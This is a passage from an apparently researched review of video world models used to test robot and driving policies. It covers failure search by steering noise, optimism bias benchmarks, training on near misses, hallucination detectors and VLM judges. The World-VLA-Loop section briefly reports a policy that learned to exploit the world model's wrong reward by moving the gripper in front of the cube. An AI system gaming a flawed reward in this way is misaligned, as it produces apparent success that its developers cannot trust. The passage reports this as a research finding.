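Because of the shuffling, the isotropy term can't detect where in the picture the numbers are. Suppose someone takes a genuine random draw and rearranges it so that the largest numbers are at the top of the frame and the smallest at the bottom. The norm stays the same, and shuffling undoes the arrangement. The third term, spectral whiteness, catches it. A Fourier transform splits the noise into coarse and fine spatial patterns, and the program averages their power within B bands of frequencies, giving p̂₁ to p̂_B. True noise has about the same power in every band, so the penalty is the variance between bands:

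C_spec = −(1/B) Σ_b (p̂_b − p̄)².

In the rearranged draw, nearly all the power would be in the coarsest patterns. The full plausibility score is a weighted sum, C_pla = λ₁C_norm + λ₂C_iso + λ₃C_spec. Seo and colleagues tuned the weights separately for each world model.

The shell is still an enormous space, and the method searches very little of it. Two random draws for Ctrl-World are typically about 340 units apart, but the program limits each step to a length of 1, so ten steps move the noise about ten units. A search that finds no failure has therefore examined only the noise near its starting draw. Seo and colleagues describe the method as local refinement of one draw and suggest combining it with several random starts.

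### A shortcut past fifty denoising steps

The vision-language model's gradient shows how each part of the video should change to make "yes" more likely, but the search needs to know how to change the noise, which becomes the video over 50 denoising steps. The exact calculation works backwards through all 50 steps, which takes a great deal of memory, and the gradient can shrink along the way. For Vista, the driving model, the exact calculation was impractical even on an H100 graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory.

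Seo and colleagues skip the denoising steps and use

∇_ε C_sem ≈ β ∇_o C_sem,

where β is a fixed number. In other words, they change the noise in the same direction in which they would like the video to change. This is possible because the noise and the compressed video have the same shape, so every number in one has a counterpart in the other. The approximation assumes that nudging one number in the noise mainly affects its counterpart in the video, and by about the same factor everywhere. Earlier research on diffusion models had found this to be roughly true.

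For Ctrl-World, the exact gradient does fit on one processor, so they could compare it with the shortcut. Only the shortcut raised the score. They suspect the exact gradient failed because the video model computes at lower precision than the gradient needs, so rounding errors build up over 50 steps. They didn't test this explanation, and the case for the shortcut rests mostly on its results.

With the shortcut, a ten-step search takes little longer than generating ten random videos and having the vision-language model judge them. The search is still slow. Vista takes one to two minutes to generate a 2.5-second clip, and a 20-step search takes about half an hour. Ctrl-World generates one second at a time, so searching a 20-second episode with ten steps per second would take 200 generations. The program also finishes searching each second before starting the next. If a slight tilt of the bag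 would make beans spill two seconds later, the search may miss the spill because the tilt alone hardly raises the score.

### A car whose real futures are known

Seo and colleagues checked for false alarms with a simulated car that drives at a constant one metre per second across a square three metres wide. The only control is steering. Each step lasts a twentieth of a second and has a 20% chance of reversing the steering, so that a command to turn left turns the car right. The car fails if it enters a circle of radius 25 centimetres in the middle of the square.

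The researchers trained a small video world model on 4,000 random drives, then tested it on 5,000 random combinations of starting position and steering commands. They ran the true simulation 10,000 times for each combination, and counted failure as possible if the car entered the circle in any run and the case as safe otherwise. The search had ten steps to find a failure in the world model's images.

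The search raised few false alarms and found most of the possible failures. A single random video often missed these failures, as did the best of ten. Classifier guidance, a common alternative that doesn't change the starting noise but pushes the image towards the target during denoising, raised many false alarms. The search also raised many when run without the plausibility terms.

Seo and colleagues also measured how far the generated images had drifted from the training images, using a separate network. Higher scores mean greater drift:

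| Method | Drift score |
|---|---|
| One random video | 167.1 |
| Search with all three plausibility terms | 171.7 |
| Search without spectral whiteness | 172.2 |
| Search without isotropy | 187.3 |
| Classifier guidance | 194.5 |
| Search without the norm term | 206.1 |
| Search with no plausibility terms | 696.6 |

The norm term matters most here, and the spectral term hardly matters. The spectral term may matter more in larger models, but Seo and colleagues' driving experiments only compared using all three terms with using none, which doesn't isolate the spectral term's effect.

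Only this experiment has a known answer for every case, and it supports the central idea. But it is an easy test, because little was new to the world model after 4,000 drives in a square three metres wide. It also doesn't test the vision-language model or the shortcut, both of which the manipulation results depend on, because the search used the distance to the circle as its score and the exact gradient.

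### One hundred failed attempts

For manipulation, Seo and colleagues chose six tasks whose outcome depends on contact: stacking two blocks, putting a knife into a light plastic bowl, pulling a knife from under a spoon, pouring coffee beans, moving an open bag of coffee, and moving an open bag of gummy bears. They first trained Ctrl-World further on 100 to 250 recordings per task of people controlling the robot. These recordings included failures, so the method needed real failures before it could find failures in generated video.

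The test set consisted of 100 other attempts that had failed on the robot. Ctrl-World received the opening images and the recorded actions, and people judged whether the generated video showed a failure. Recall was 54% with unsteered generation and 94% with the search. Seo and colleagues report that the search beat two unsteered baselines, a single video and the best of several with the same budget as the search. They don't specify in their summary which baseline scored 54%, so it may not be the stronger one. Either way, a gap of 40 percentage points on 100 attempts is far too large to be chance. The 54% also fits the optimism bias of video world models, since without steering Ctrl-World showed a success in nearly half of the cases where the robot had failed.

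To judge how far to trust a flag, an engineer needs to know how often the search flags successful attempts, as well as its recall. In an appendix, Seo and colleagues report that they also ran the search on successful recordings, and it found a possible failure for some of them but not all. They argue that this share isn't strictly a false-positive rate, because a robot that got the bag into the container once may have been lucky, and they judged many of the flagged attempts risky when they watched them.

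That is a fair point about the label, but it doesn't establish the search's precision. For the policy considered earlier, which fails once in 20 attempts, a search with 94% recall that also flagged 10% of the successes would produce flags of which about one in three were actual failures. If it flagged half of the successes, about one in eleven would be. Finding out how many of the flagged successes were lucky would require repeated robot trials of the same actions, and Seo and colleagues report no such trials.

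### Collisions the model had never seen

The driving experiments show what happens when a failure is missing from the training data. Vista predicts what a car's front camera will see over the next 2.5 seconds, given the car's planned path. Seo and colleagues further trained a copy of Vista on driving videos that included dashboard-camera footage of collisions. They then searched for collisions using both this copy and the original model, which had not been trained on any.

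The original model could not produce a collision even with the search. An evaluation model not used in the search rated the original model's videos as a worse match for "collision" than unsteered videos from the retrained copy. In one example, the other vehicle disappeared from the road just before the impact would have happened.

Seo and colleagues take this as evidence that the search doesn't force arbitrary events into a video. Similarly, the search produced spills from an open coffee bag, but not from a closed one or from a bag of sticky candy. In another driving example, they searched for a future in which the gap to the car ahead shrinks, and the car ahead stayed where it was while the camera car drove on. Without the plausibility terms, the car ahead warped and slid backwards.

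The vanishing vehicle is still a problem for a safety engineer. If the search finds no collision, the planned path may be safe, or the model may be unable to generate a collision. The engineer can't tell which unless someone watches the video and notices that a vehicle has disappeared.

Ordinary noise doesn't guarantee a physically possible future either. In the video from Guo and colleagues, the sponge became a towel without any search. If a mistake like that happens to look like a failure, the search can select it without leaving the shell. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't correct a world model whose ordinary videos are physically impossible.

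In the retrained driving model, the search produced videos that matched the requested events better than random sampling did. The test covered 100 scenes from eight kinds of traffic event, such as a pedestrian crossing or a vehicle merging, and 200 scenes just before a collision. In a small additional test on five rare events, 20 steps of search did better than the best of 40 random videos. Video quality fell slightly in the later steps even with the plausibility terms, and fell more without them. More steps would therefore find more events but make the videos less realistic, and there is no obvious stopping point.

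### Acting on the flags

The only experiment that carries the search results back to a real robot uses them to weight training data. Seo and colleagues collected 40 successful demonstrations for each task and ran the search on every one. If the generated video still ended in success, the demonstration kept a weight of 1. If the search found a failure, the weight dropped to 0.1. The weight set both how often training used a demonstration and how much it counted each time, so a flagged demonstration had roughly a hundredth of the normal influence. They then fine-tuned one copy of the π0.5 policy on the weighted demonstrations and, for comparison, another on the same demonstrations with equal weights.

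Each policy made 20 attempts per task on the robot. The success rate was 39% with equal weights and 71% with the weights from the search, which did better on every task.

All of these demonstrations had succeeded, so under the strict count of the four-way table every flag was an invented failure. Yet ignoring the flagged demonstrations in training made the policy much better, which suggests that many of them were riskier ways to do the task. If the flags had been arbitrary, the policy would have had less to learn from and would probably have done no better or slightly worse. This improvement is better evidence for the flags than the recall figure, because it comes from new attempts on the robot.

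This evidence is still indirect. A demonstration in which someone carries the bag high and at an angle might be a poor example for several reasons, and the search could pick it out even if the spill in the video would never happen. Seo and colleagues also didn't train a policy with the same number of demonstrations down-weighted at random, or with weights from unsteered videos. Without those comparisons, we can't tell how much of the 32-percentage-point gain came from the search and how much from training on fewer, more uniform demonstrations.

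## Failures the world model hides: generated success after actions that should fail

The optimism bias that led Seo and colleagues' unsteered manipulation model to hide nearly half of the robot's failures probably comes from the training data. Most robot recordings exist so that policies can imitate them, and *MiraBench*, which a group at Peking University published in May 2026, describes the exclusion of failed attempts from such collections as nearly universal. (DROID is an exception.)

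In recordings like these, when a gripper closes next to an orange, the orange almost always goes up with it. A world model can predict the recordings well by learning only that pattern. Learning what happens when the fingers close two centimetres too far to the left would improve its predictions little, because the recordings contain very few cases where those two centimetres changed the outcome.

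### When the scene outweighs the action

The *MiraBench* team describes the effect as a product of two factors:

p(v | o, a) ∝ p_prior(v | o) · p_residual(v | o, a),

where v is the generated video, o the opening picture and a the robot's actions. The first factor is how likely the video is given the picture alone, and the second adjusts this for the actions. Suppose that nearly all training episodes with a similar opening ended well, so the picture alone makes success 19 times as likely as failure. The actions describe a gripper closing beside the orange, and the second factor makes failure four times as likely as success. Multiplied together, the two still favour success by almost five to one, and the model will show the orange rising in about 83% of its videos.

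The model in this example responds to the actions, but too weakly. It might still generate a correct video when the gripper stays a metre from the orange. A near miss gives weaker evidence of failure, so the picture is more likely to outweigh it. The equation is a hypothesis, and the team didn't measure the two factors separately.

To measure the bias, the team starts with actions that succeed and alters them so that the task g should fail. Let v̂⁻ be the video that the world model generates from the altered actions, v*⁻ what would really happen, and Y a label that is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Optimism bias is then

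OB = E[ Y(v̂⁻, g) | Y(v*⁻, g) = 0 ],

the share of failing action sequences that the model shows as successes. The benchmark reports 1 − OB under the name failure preservation. This is recall, as in the four-way table, except that it concerns deliberately spoiled actions instead of a policy's own mistakes.

### Spoiling a successful grasp

The team uses six alterations. Each keeps the opening picture and changes only some of the robot's joints for part of the episode.

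| Alteration | Change to the actions | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Weak grip | Halve the left hand's commands from 40% of the way through | The object slips |
| Premature release | Cut the left hand's commands to 2% between 40% and 80% | The object drops in mid-air |
| Early opening | Run the left hand a quarter of the episode ahead of the arm | The hand opens before it reaches the target |
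| Shaking | Add three cycles of oscillation to both arms between 25% and 70% | No stable grasp forms |
| Tilted wrist | Turn both wrists by 0.8 radians, about 46 degrees, between 15% and 85% | The hand meets the object at the wrong angle |
| Overshoot | Enlarge the left arm's movement by 30% between 10% and 75% | The hand misses the object |

Every task gets the first two alterations and one of the other four. The team considers the altered actions certain to fail under correct physics but reports no robot trials of them. A few of the "false" successes may therefore be correct, since a hand at half strength might still hold a folded cloth.

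The team tested 12 model configurations, six that receive the robot's actions as numbers and six that receive a written description. A vision-language model, InternVL3-78B, compares seven frames from late in the altered video with the same moments in the unaltered one. If it finds the object in the same general place in at least four of the seven comparisons, the test counts the world model as biased. People also annotated 906 generated videos across all parts of the benchmark. The automatic judge agreed with 87.8% of their 294 clear-cut labels for optimism bias.

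All six configurations with reported numbers preserved fewer than half of the failures. Four are versions of DreamDojo, a robot world model trained largely on videos of people and available with 2 or 14 billion parameters. The team tested each size before and after further training on recordings of the humanoid robot GR-1. Most of these recordings show successful work.

| DreamDojo version | Tasks completed with ordinary actions | Failures preserved |
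|---|---|---|
| 2 billion, before GR-1 training | 14% | 48.7% |
| 2 billion, after GR-1 training | 92% | 23.1% |
| 14 billion, before GR-1 training | 18% | 12.8% |
| 14 billion, after GR-1 training | 92% | 12.8% |

Training the smaller model on successes raised its task completion from 14% to 92% but made it preserve less than half as many failures, as the two-factor account predicts. Before this training, the larger model preserved far fewer failures than the smaller one (12.8% against 48.7%). The team concludes that neither a larger model nor more training on successes fixes the bias.

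However, the rows before GR-1 training are hard to interpret. The formal definition depends on whether the altered video shows a success, but the judge only checks whether the object ended up in the same place as in the unaltered video. A model that leaves the apple on the table in both videos therefore counts as biased, and before GR-1 training both models failed at more than 80% of ordinary tasks. The larger model's low score may mean only that little happened in either video. This problem nearly disappears after GR-1 training, because the unaltered videos usually show a success, so the fair comparison between model sizes is 23.1% against 12.8%. Nearly all the published percentages are consistent with 39 comparisons per model. That would mean nine preserved failures against five, a difference that could easily be chance.

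The measured level of bias toward success still holds. Once DreamDojo had learned to complete ordinary tasks, spoiling the actions still left the object where the original actions had put it in 77% of cases for the smaller model and 87% for the larger. Two versions of Cosmos-GR1, another model with GR-1 training, reproduced 17.5% and 15.4% of failures.

The models that work from text did better, preserving between 30.8% and 87.2%. The best was Wan 2.1, a general video generator with no training on robot manipulation, which fits the idea that successful demonstrations cause the bias. But these models had an easier task in one respect, because the prompt names the fault, for example that the robot lets go of the apple too early. Other prompts make the scores harder to interpret. The prompt for the tilted wrist describes the robot grasping the apple awkwardly and then placing it in the crate,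 so a video that follows it exactly would count as biased.

### Comparing the video with what really happened

*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) compares generated videos with recordings of real attempts, so it doesn't have to assume which actions fail. The benchmark has 335 recorded episodes, some with two kinds of robot and some with human hands. The tasks are picking up fruit, hanging towels, pouring coloured water and pulling drawers. Most episodes last about two minutes and contain several attempts in a row, about 40% of which failed. Each world model receives the first frame and the recorded actions, and its video should match the recording.

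In one example, the real gripper closes without catching the fruit, but the generated gripper follows the same path and lifts it. To score such cases, GPT-5.5 lists simple facts about the last real frame of each attempt, such as "the banana is on the table", and then checks whether they hold in the generated frame.

The models predicted the robot much better than the things it handled. On a scale from 0 to 100 for how closely the generated positions match the real ones, IRASim scored 78.8 for the arm and 29.1 for the objects, and NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 and 45.4. Duan and colleagues found the same gap in all seven models, for both robots and for human hands. The recorded actions largely determine where the arm goes, but the model has to predict whether the fruit moves with it.

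The scores also fell with time. These are the results for the robot on which the team collected most of its data, the AgiBot G2, with people controlling it:

| World model | Outcomes correct, first 30 seconds | Outcomes correct, whole episode | Positions correct, first 30 seconds | Positions correct, whole episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 73 | 60 | 81 | 73 |
| IRASim | 56 | 42 | 54 | 38 |
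| DreamDojo | 53 | 38 | 54 | 18 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53 | 33 | 67 | 25 |
| Ctrl-World | 51 | 38 | 57 | 29 |

The whole-episode scores include the first 30 seconds, so the later part of each video would score lower on its own. The facts for a fruit scene can include fruit that the robot never touched, and a model can get those right by leaving the fruit where it was, so a score of 60 doesn't mean that 60% of attempts ended correctly.

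These scores fall when the model invents a failure as well as when it hides one. In another example, the real robot closed every drawer, but the generated video left one open although the arm moved almost correctly. The decline over two minutes probably includes both kinds of error, since a scene that has drifted or blurred can show a false success or a false failure. Duan and colleagues establish that a model can follow the arm closely and still get the outcome wrong, but their results don't show how often the wrong outcome was a success.

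People controlled the robots in most of these episodes, but 60 come from a π0.5 policy running on the real AgiBot. Its movements include hesitation, jitter and corrections, so they better represent the actions a policy test would feed into the model. IRASim scored 62 for outcomes and GE-Sim 2.0 scored 57, with error margins of about seven points each, so neither is clearly ahead. Ctrl-World scored 27. All these tests used actions fixed in advance. In a closed loop, the policy chooses its actions from the generated video, so if it sees fruit in its gripper it will carry it to the basket, and the rollout will continue as a success. On the real robot, the same policy would see an empty gripper and might try again.

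Such tests are still rare. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026), a survey of 160 benchmarks, describes counterfactual capability, roughly the ability to predict what other actions would have led to, as "nearly unmeasured". Only four of the benchmarks follow a prediction through to an executed action.

### Interpreting a search that finds nothing

Suppose a policy either always handles a certain scene correctly or always drops the object, and a tester considers the two equally likely. The tester runs one rollout in the world model, and the policy appears to succeed. If the model shows 86% of real failures, as X Square's did, the chance that the policy drops the object falls from 50% to about 12%. If it shows only 23%, as the smaller DreamDojo did after GR-1 training, the chance falls only to about 43%. Both results ignore failures that appear only in the model, which would change them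 slightly.

Running more rollouts helps if the model's misses are random. With a 23% chance of revealing the failure per rollout, ten rollouts would have a 93% chance of revealing it at least once. But the two-factor account gives a reason to expect the misses to repeat, because every rollout starts from the same picture, and that picture favours success. In the extreme case, the model can't generate the failure at all, so no number of rollouts would reveal it.

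Steering the noise falls between these cases. Seo and colleagues' search revealed most of the hidden failures in their manipulation model, but it couldn't produce a collision in their driving model until they trained that model on collision footage.

Optimism bias also makes the flags less reliable, unless the model generates correspondingly fewer false failures. If recall dropped to 23% for the policy that fails once in 20 attempts, the flags from 1,000 rollouts would include about 12 real failures and the same 99 false ones. About one flag in ten would then be real, instead of three in ten.

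This bias affects some tests less than others. The models predict the arm much better than the objects, so a test that depends on where the gripper goes should be more trustworthy than one that depends on whether a grasp holds. If the policy reaches for the banana instead of the brush, or moves the gripper towards a hand, the tester can see the mistake before anything is lifted. With the laptop and scissors, the model may well show the lid closing flat and leave out the cracked screen, but the tester can still see that the policy closed the lid. Spills, slips and drops have no such early sign. Unfamiliar behaviour adds to the risk. For example, Quevedo and colleagues' model greatly overestimated the success of noisy actions.

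A video that correctly shows a failure can still be scored as a success if the judge misreads it. Khose, Zhang and colleagues, who built the WFM-Eval framework for evaluating generated robot videos, found that no single vision-language model reliably predicts whether a task was completed. The models err in opposite directions, but combining several of them doesn't cancel the errors. A judge biased towards success adds missed failures to those the world model has already hidden.

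### Training on near misses

The direct remedy is to train the world model on failures as well as successes. *World-VLA-Loop* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on near misses, in which a small error in the gripper's position makes the robot fail. These look so similar to successes that the model can only predict the outcome by attending to the details of the movement. Policies also make these mistakes often.

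The group first trained its model on 35,000 simulated episodes of success and failure, then adapted it to each new task with roughly 50 successes and 50 near misses. On the real robot, these came from people steering the arm and from a policy's own attempts. A small additional network predicts from the video model's internal representation whether the attempt succeeds. Training the two together pushes the video model to represent success and failure differently.

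To test the result, Liu and colleagues replayed recorded actions and counted how often the generated video ended in the same outcome as the recording. On a real robot arm that had to put a cup on a plate, the outcomes agreed in 90% of 50 attempts. Without the near misses, agreement fell to 54%. If about half of the test attempts were failures, a model that always showed a success would score about the same. With the near misses but without the success predictor, agreement was 80%. On two simulated tasks, the near misses raised agreement from 60% to 92% and from 66% to 90%.

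This is the most direct evidence that failure data reduce the bias, and part of it comes from recordings of a real robot. However, invented failures and hidden ones both lower agreement, and the group doesn't report them separately. Removing the near misses also left the model with less training data, which may account for some of the drop. The paper describes the test samples as "within set", which suggests scenes much like those in training, whereas a failure search looks for unfamiliar ones. For a second real task, pushing a cube into a dustpan, agreement was 84%, but the group gives no figure for training without near misses.

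The same experiments show why one round of failure data may not be enough. The group used the world model to train a policy by trial and error, and the policy learned to move the gripper in front of the cube, which the world model wrongly rewarded. After the group recorded the new policy on the robot and added those attempts to the training data, the next policy no longer did this. On the real robot, success at pushing the cube rose from 8 in 30 attempts to 12 after the first round and 16 after the second, and success with the cup rose from 4 to 11 to 15. In a failure search, near misses recorded with an earlier policy may therefore not cover the current policy's mistakes.

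### Matched pairs and transplanted failures

Collecting failures doesn't guarantee that the model learns what distinguishes them from successes. *WORLDGUIDE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pairs each successful segment with the most similar-looking failed segment of the same task, taken from around the moment when things went wrong, and trains the model to represent the two differently. The model predicts compressed features of future frames instead of video, so there is no generated video to check for false successes. The researchers instead tested whether the features separate failures from successes. One measure was the probability that a simple classifier gives a randomly chosen failure a higher failure score than a randomly chosen success, where 50% is guessing. The matched pairs raised this probability from 81% to 87% across whole episodes, and from 75% to 85% close to the moment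 of failure.

Two common ways of scoring a predicted future, its similarity to the goal and its prediction error, stayed at 47% to 50% even though the model had trained on failures. Information about failures was available, but neither score captured it, so a search that relied on either would have done no better than chance.

The group also used the model to help train policies. On RoboTwin, a set of simulated two-armed tasks, the policy succeeded 82.4% of the time when the model was trained only on successes, 83.0% when it was also trained on failures, and 85.7% when it was trained with matched pairs. With randomly varied scenes, the figures were 81.9%, 83.5% and 86.1%. The pairs improved the success rate more than the failures alone did. On a real robot, the resulting policy succeeded in 11 of 60 attempts and π0.5 in 7 of 60, a difference too small to show which is better. The two policies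 also differ in design, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of failure data.

Real failures remain scarce, so *FailureGen* (Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala, 2026) tries to generate synthetic ones. It adapts one of NVIDIA's Cosmos world models to 66 real episodes of a two-armed robot that picks up a reel of electronic parts, passes it from one arm to the other and stacks it. It then inserts the motion from a failed episode, such as a dropped reel, into a successful one, and the model generates what follows. The 108 insertions yielded 75 usable failure clips, 69 of which showed the intended kind of failure.

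Santhosh and colleagues used the clips to train a failure detector and tested it on a separate session of real recordings. With the clips, the detector caught 33 of 36 failures and raised no alarms in 41 clean episodes. The best detector trained without them caught 28 failures and raised alarms in five clean episodes. This suggests the generated failures resembled real ones closely enough to be useful for training. But they didn't measure whether their world model became less optimistic or repeat the transplanted motions on the robot. The remaining 33 transplants don't answer this question either, because a motion that drops a reel in one scene may work in another. Training a world model on such clips would also pass on the blind spots of the model that generated them.

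Training on failure data alone has not removed the problem so far. Duan and colleagues adapted their models to the AgiBot with 1,779 episodes, about a fifth of them failed or poor attempts, and measured the outcome scores in the table above after that training. Ctrl-World was also trained on failures, from DROID and from Seo and colleagues' own tasks, but without steering it still showed many failures as successes. The gains in *World-VLA-Loop* came from near misses on the task being tested, which developers can't collect for accidents that nobody has thought of yet.

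## Failures the world model invents, and how to screen them before a robot trial

An invented failure appears to the tester as a video of a robot doing something wrong. The world model may have generated the scene incorrectly, the policy may have responded appropriately to an incorrect image, or the judge may have labelled a successful attempt as a failure.

### How a rollout fails when the policy is not at fault

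*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* shows an example in which a new object appears in the video while the gripper is handling another. The policy then has to act on a picture that contains both. If the new object blocks the way to the bowl, the arm may swerve and drop what it is carrying, which looks to the tester like the robot's mistake. The paper lists contact, particularly with small objects, as an unsolved difficulty for the simulator.

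Khose, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WFM-Eval*, distinguish four errors of this sort: an object appears, an object disappears, an object drifts away from where it should be, or an object jumps. Their software locates every object in every frame and compares its position with a real recording of the same task. For Cosmos Predict2, one of NVIDIA's video models, it counted about 11 appearances and disappearances per 100 frames on recordings of the GR-1 humanoid and about 34 on recordings of AgiBot's two-armed robots. Of the five models tested, Predict2 had the best overall hallucination score on the first robot and the worst on the second. A low error rate on one robot is therefore a poor guide to another. (These models worked from a picture and a written instruction, not from robot actions.)

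The errors are also unevenly distributed, which the average doesn't show. When Khose and colleagues compared Predict2 with its successor, Predict2.5, on the humanoid, the newer model produced a cluster of clips with the worst possible score, mostly in scenes the older one had handled cleanly. A failure search would tend to pick out clips like these.

Contact errors can be harder to notice. In a test from *GE-Sim 2.0* (2026), which describes a world model for two-armed robots, the real robot unplugs a desk lamp and the lamp goes dark. Ctrl-World and DreamDojo received the same recorded actions, but neither followed the movement properly or showed the lamp going out. Anyone judging the task by the lamp would record a failure.

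Disagreement between camera views can mislead the policy. If the overhead view shows an orange in the gripper and the wrist view shows an empty gripper, the policy may open the gripper to try again. Wrist cameras add another difficulty because the whole picture shifts whenever the arm moves. A model that doesn't separate the camera's motion from an object's could show a stationary cup sliding across the table. *GE-Sim 2.0* therefore gives its model each pixel's viewing direction to help it separate the two.

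The joint angles that the policy receives can also be wrong even when the picture looks right, because many simulators assume that the arm went where the policy sent it. *GE-Sim 2.0* adds a small network that estimates the joint angles from the video model's internal features and passes them to the policy. *GE-Sim 2.0* measures the effect by running a π0.5 policy on six tasks, 20 attempts each, and comparing every real outcome with the simulated closed-loop result from the same start.

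| World model | Real successes also shown as successes | Outcomes that agree |
|---|---|---|
| Ctrl-World | 25% | 63% |
| GE-Sim 2.0 without estimated joint angles | 67% | 74% |
| GE-Sim 2.0 with estimated joint angles | 82% | 81% |

The middle column, which the paper calls "recall", counts successes, not failures. Ctrl-World showed three in four real successes as failures, while the full version of GE-Sim 2.0 did so for fewer than one in five and the X Square model for about one in ten. Guo and colleagues built Ctrl-World for a single Panda arm, which probably explains part of its poor result here. The gap between the two versions of GE-Sim 2.0 is less certain because it is based only on the successful attempts among the 120.

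A world model can also miss a real failure. In *WMPO*, a paper on training policies inside a world model, Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2025) had a robot fit a square piece over a stick with five millimetres of clearance. They adapted their world model to 128 of the policy's own attempts, and it learned to show the piece failing to go on when it was misaligned. But in one attempt the real piece jammed, and the generated video was accurate until the final frame but missed the jam.

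That is a hidden failure, and Zhu and colleagues describe such errors as relatively rare. It is harder to spot than the object that comes from nowhere in the Veo video, because a square piece sliding over a stick is possible and is what the task should look like. An equally small error in the other direction would produce an invented failure, in which the piece jams in the video but slides on in reality.

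### Predicting where the model will hallucinate

Hansen and Wang (2026) argue in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* that hallucinations concentrate in situations that were rare in the training data. To test this, they needed to know exactly what a model had been trained on, so they built a dataset of 65,600 episodes (427 hours of video) from 210 simulated tasks, including robot manipulation, walking, mazes and arcade games. They trained a 350-million-parameter world model on 200 of the tasks and held out the other ten.

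In Hansen and Wang's model, an encoder compresses each frame into a code, a dynamics model predicts the next code from the previous codes and the action, and a decoder turns the code back into a picture. Hansen and Wang distinguish three kinds of hallucination.

- **Perceptual.** The encoder and decoder misrepresent the scene before anything moves. Given an unfamiliar maze, the model may reproduce the player and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from its training data.
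- **Action-marginalized.** The predicted future barely depends on the action. The video looks plausible, but it would look much the same if the robot had received other commands.
- **Scene-diverging.** As the rollout continues, something physically implausible happens. In the game Pong, the ball jumps back into play after a point.

A perceptual error might put the handle of an unfamiliar cup in the wrong place, so the policy reaches there. If the model ignores an action, the fingers may stay open after the policy commands them to close. The object in the Veo video resembles a scene-diverging error.

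Three signals serve as warnings, and none of them needs labels or extra training. The first is the round-trip error. If ẑ is the predicted code for the next frame, then

u_r = ‖ẑ − Encode(Decode(ẑ))‖.

The first signal measures how much the code changes when the program decodes it into a picture and encodes that picture again. The change should be small for a normal scene and is usually larger for a garbled one. The second signal, flow instability, measures how much the model's estimate of the clean frame changes in the later denoising steps. The third is the variance between several predictions made from the same history and action but different starting noise.

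All three rise when a lot is moving, even if the model is right. Hansen and Wang therefore divide each by m, the typical amount of change from one frame to the next.

They tested the signals on about 9,000 held-out clips of 24 frames. They measured video quality by how much better the generated frames matched the real ones than a frozen copy of the last frame did. Each signal had a rank correlation of about −0.8 with this measure, so stronger warnings went with poorer video. They also checked how well each signal identified two of the three kinds of hallucination. In the table, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

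| Signal | Model ignores actions | Scene diverges |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip error | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Flow instability | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Variance between noise draws | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Scene motion alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours in the data | 0.814 | 0.731 |

In the right-hand column, the amount of motion alone scores 0.927, slightly better than the round-trip error, so the results there are less impressive than they look. This is probably because a scene counts as diverging if the generated video is no better than a frozen frame, which is hard to beat when little moves. The other column is better evidence, since all three signals clearly outperform scene motion there. Hansen and Wang also aggregated these scores by task, which makes them weaker evidence of whether a signal can pick out one bad rollout among good ones of the same task.

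The table omits perceptual errors, but another experiment shows how much they matter. On the ten unfamiliar tasks, the generated video was far worse than a frozen frame. Training only the dynamics model on 50 new episodes per task hardly helped, but when Hansen and Wang also retrained the encoder and decoder, the video became better than a frozen frame. The model had predicted these scenes poorly because its original encoder and decoder could not represent them. This problem may be smaller in most robot world models, which start from general video generators. The encoder and decoder of one such generator, Wan 2.1, reproduced the unfamiliar scenes about as well as familiar ones.

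If gaps in the data cause hallucinations, filling the gaps should reduce them. Drawing training clips evenly from all tasks, instead of in proportion to their length, improved all three signals and made the model more responsive to actions. Hansen and Wang then collected new data by running the actions with the highest predicted round-trip error. With 50 such episodes per unfamiliar task, the score of a planner that used the model rose from 0.276 to 0.325 on a scale from 0 to 1. Data from expert policies or human players gave 0.362. These differences are rough because each task had only three test episodes.

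Hansen and Wang acknowledge that their model is small and all their tasks are simulated, so the signals may work less well in models with billions of parameters or on real recordings with noisy sensors and hidden objects. The signals are also limited for a failure search because they predict how far off the pixels will be, and the outcome can depend on very few pixels, as it does when a square piece jams on a stick.

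Other groups train a network to give the warning. Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, add one that estimates, for each small piece of the compressed video, the probability q that its error is below a chosen threshold. One version trains with the penalty (q − y)², where y is 1 if the piece was accurate and 0 if not. If pieces like this one are accurate with probability p, the expected penalty is

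p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²,

which is lowest when q = p, so the network does best by reporting the true probability. The result is a heat map over the video, and a tester can check whether the uncertain region includes the spot where the gripper touches the object.

Mei and colleagues trained the network on real robot recordings and report that it also recognised unfamiliar conditions on a real WidowX arm. But their later survey, *Robotic Video World Models*, cautions that such methods guarantee calibrated estimates only for situations like those in the training data, and a failure search is meant to go beyond those situations.

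*HaWMPO* uses a network to score chunks of eight generated frames for hallucination. The network receives the chunk, the robot's actions, the current image and the opening image of the rollout. Its training examples come from both successful and failed recordings, with the real footage as the reference, because a failed task does not by itself indicate hallucination. A detector that treated task failure as hallucination would discard the failures a tester is looking for.

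### When the judge is wrong

A judge can misread an accurate video and flag a failure that isn't there. Khose and colleagues had people label 468 generated robot videos and compared several VLM judges with those labels. The best, Kimi-K2.5, was right 74.4% of the time and had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 69.5%. Qwen2.5-VL labelled too many videos as failures, which would add false flags, while Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5-14B labelled too many as successes and would discard real failures.

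A judge trained for the task does better than a general model. *GE-Sim 2.0* adapts a vision-language model to recognise success frame by frame, using recordings in which people had marked the moment of success. The trained judge was right in 79% of generated rollouts and 87% of real recordings, compared with 60% and 58% for Qwen3.5-122B, a much larger general model. On towel folding, however, the trained judge was right in only 65% of generated rollouts and 60% of real recordings.

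The developers attribute the judge's eight-point drop in accuracy from real to generated video to errors in the generated footage. The drop may be closer to six points, because the plain average of the six task scores for generated video is 81%, not 79%. Its exact size is also uncertain, with only 20 real recordings per task. Still, a judge's accuracy on generated video can't be assumed to match its accuracy on real recordings.

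*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, recommends as a general rule that developers measure a judge's errors on the kind of video it will judge. It names two policy-evaluation systems, WorldEval and WorldGym, whose developers never measured these errors on generated rollouts. It also points out that a generated rollout needs two judgments, one on whether the task succeeded and one on whether the video is faithful.

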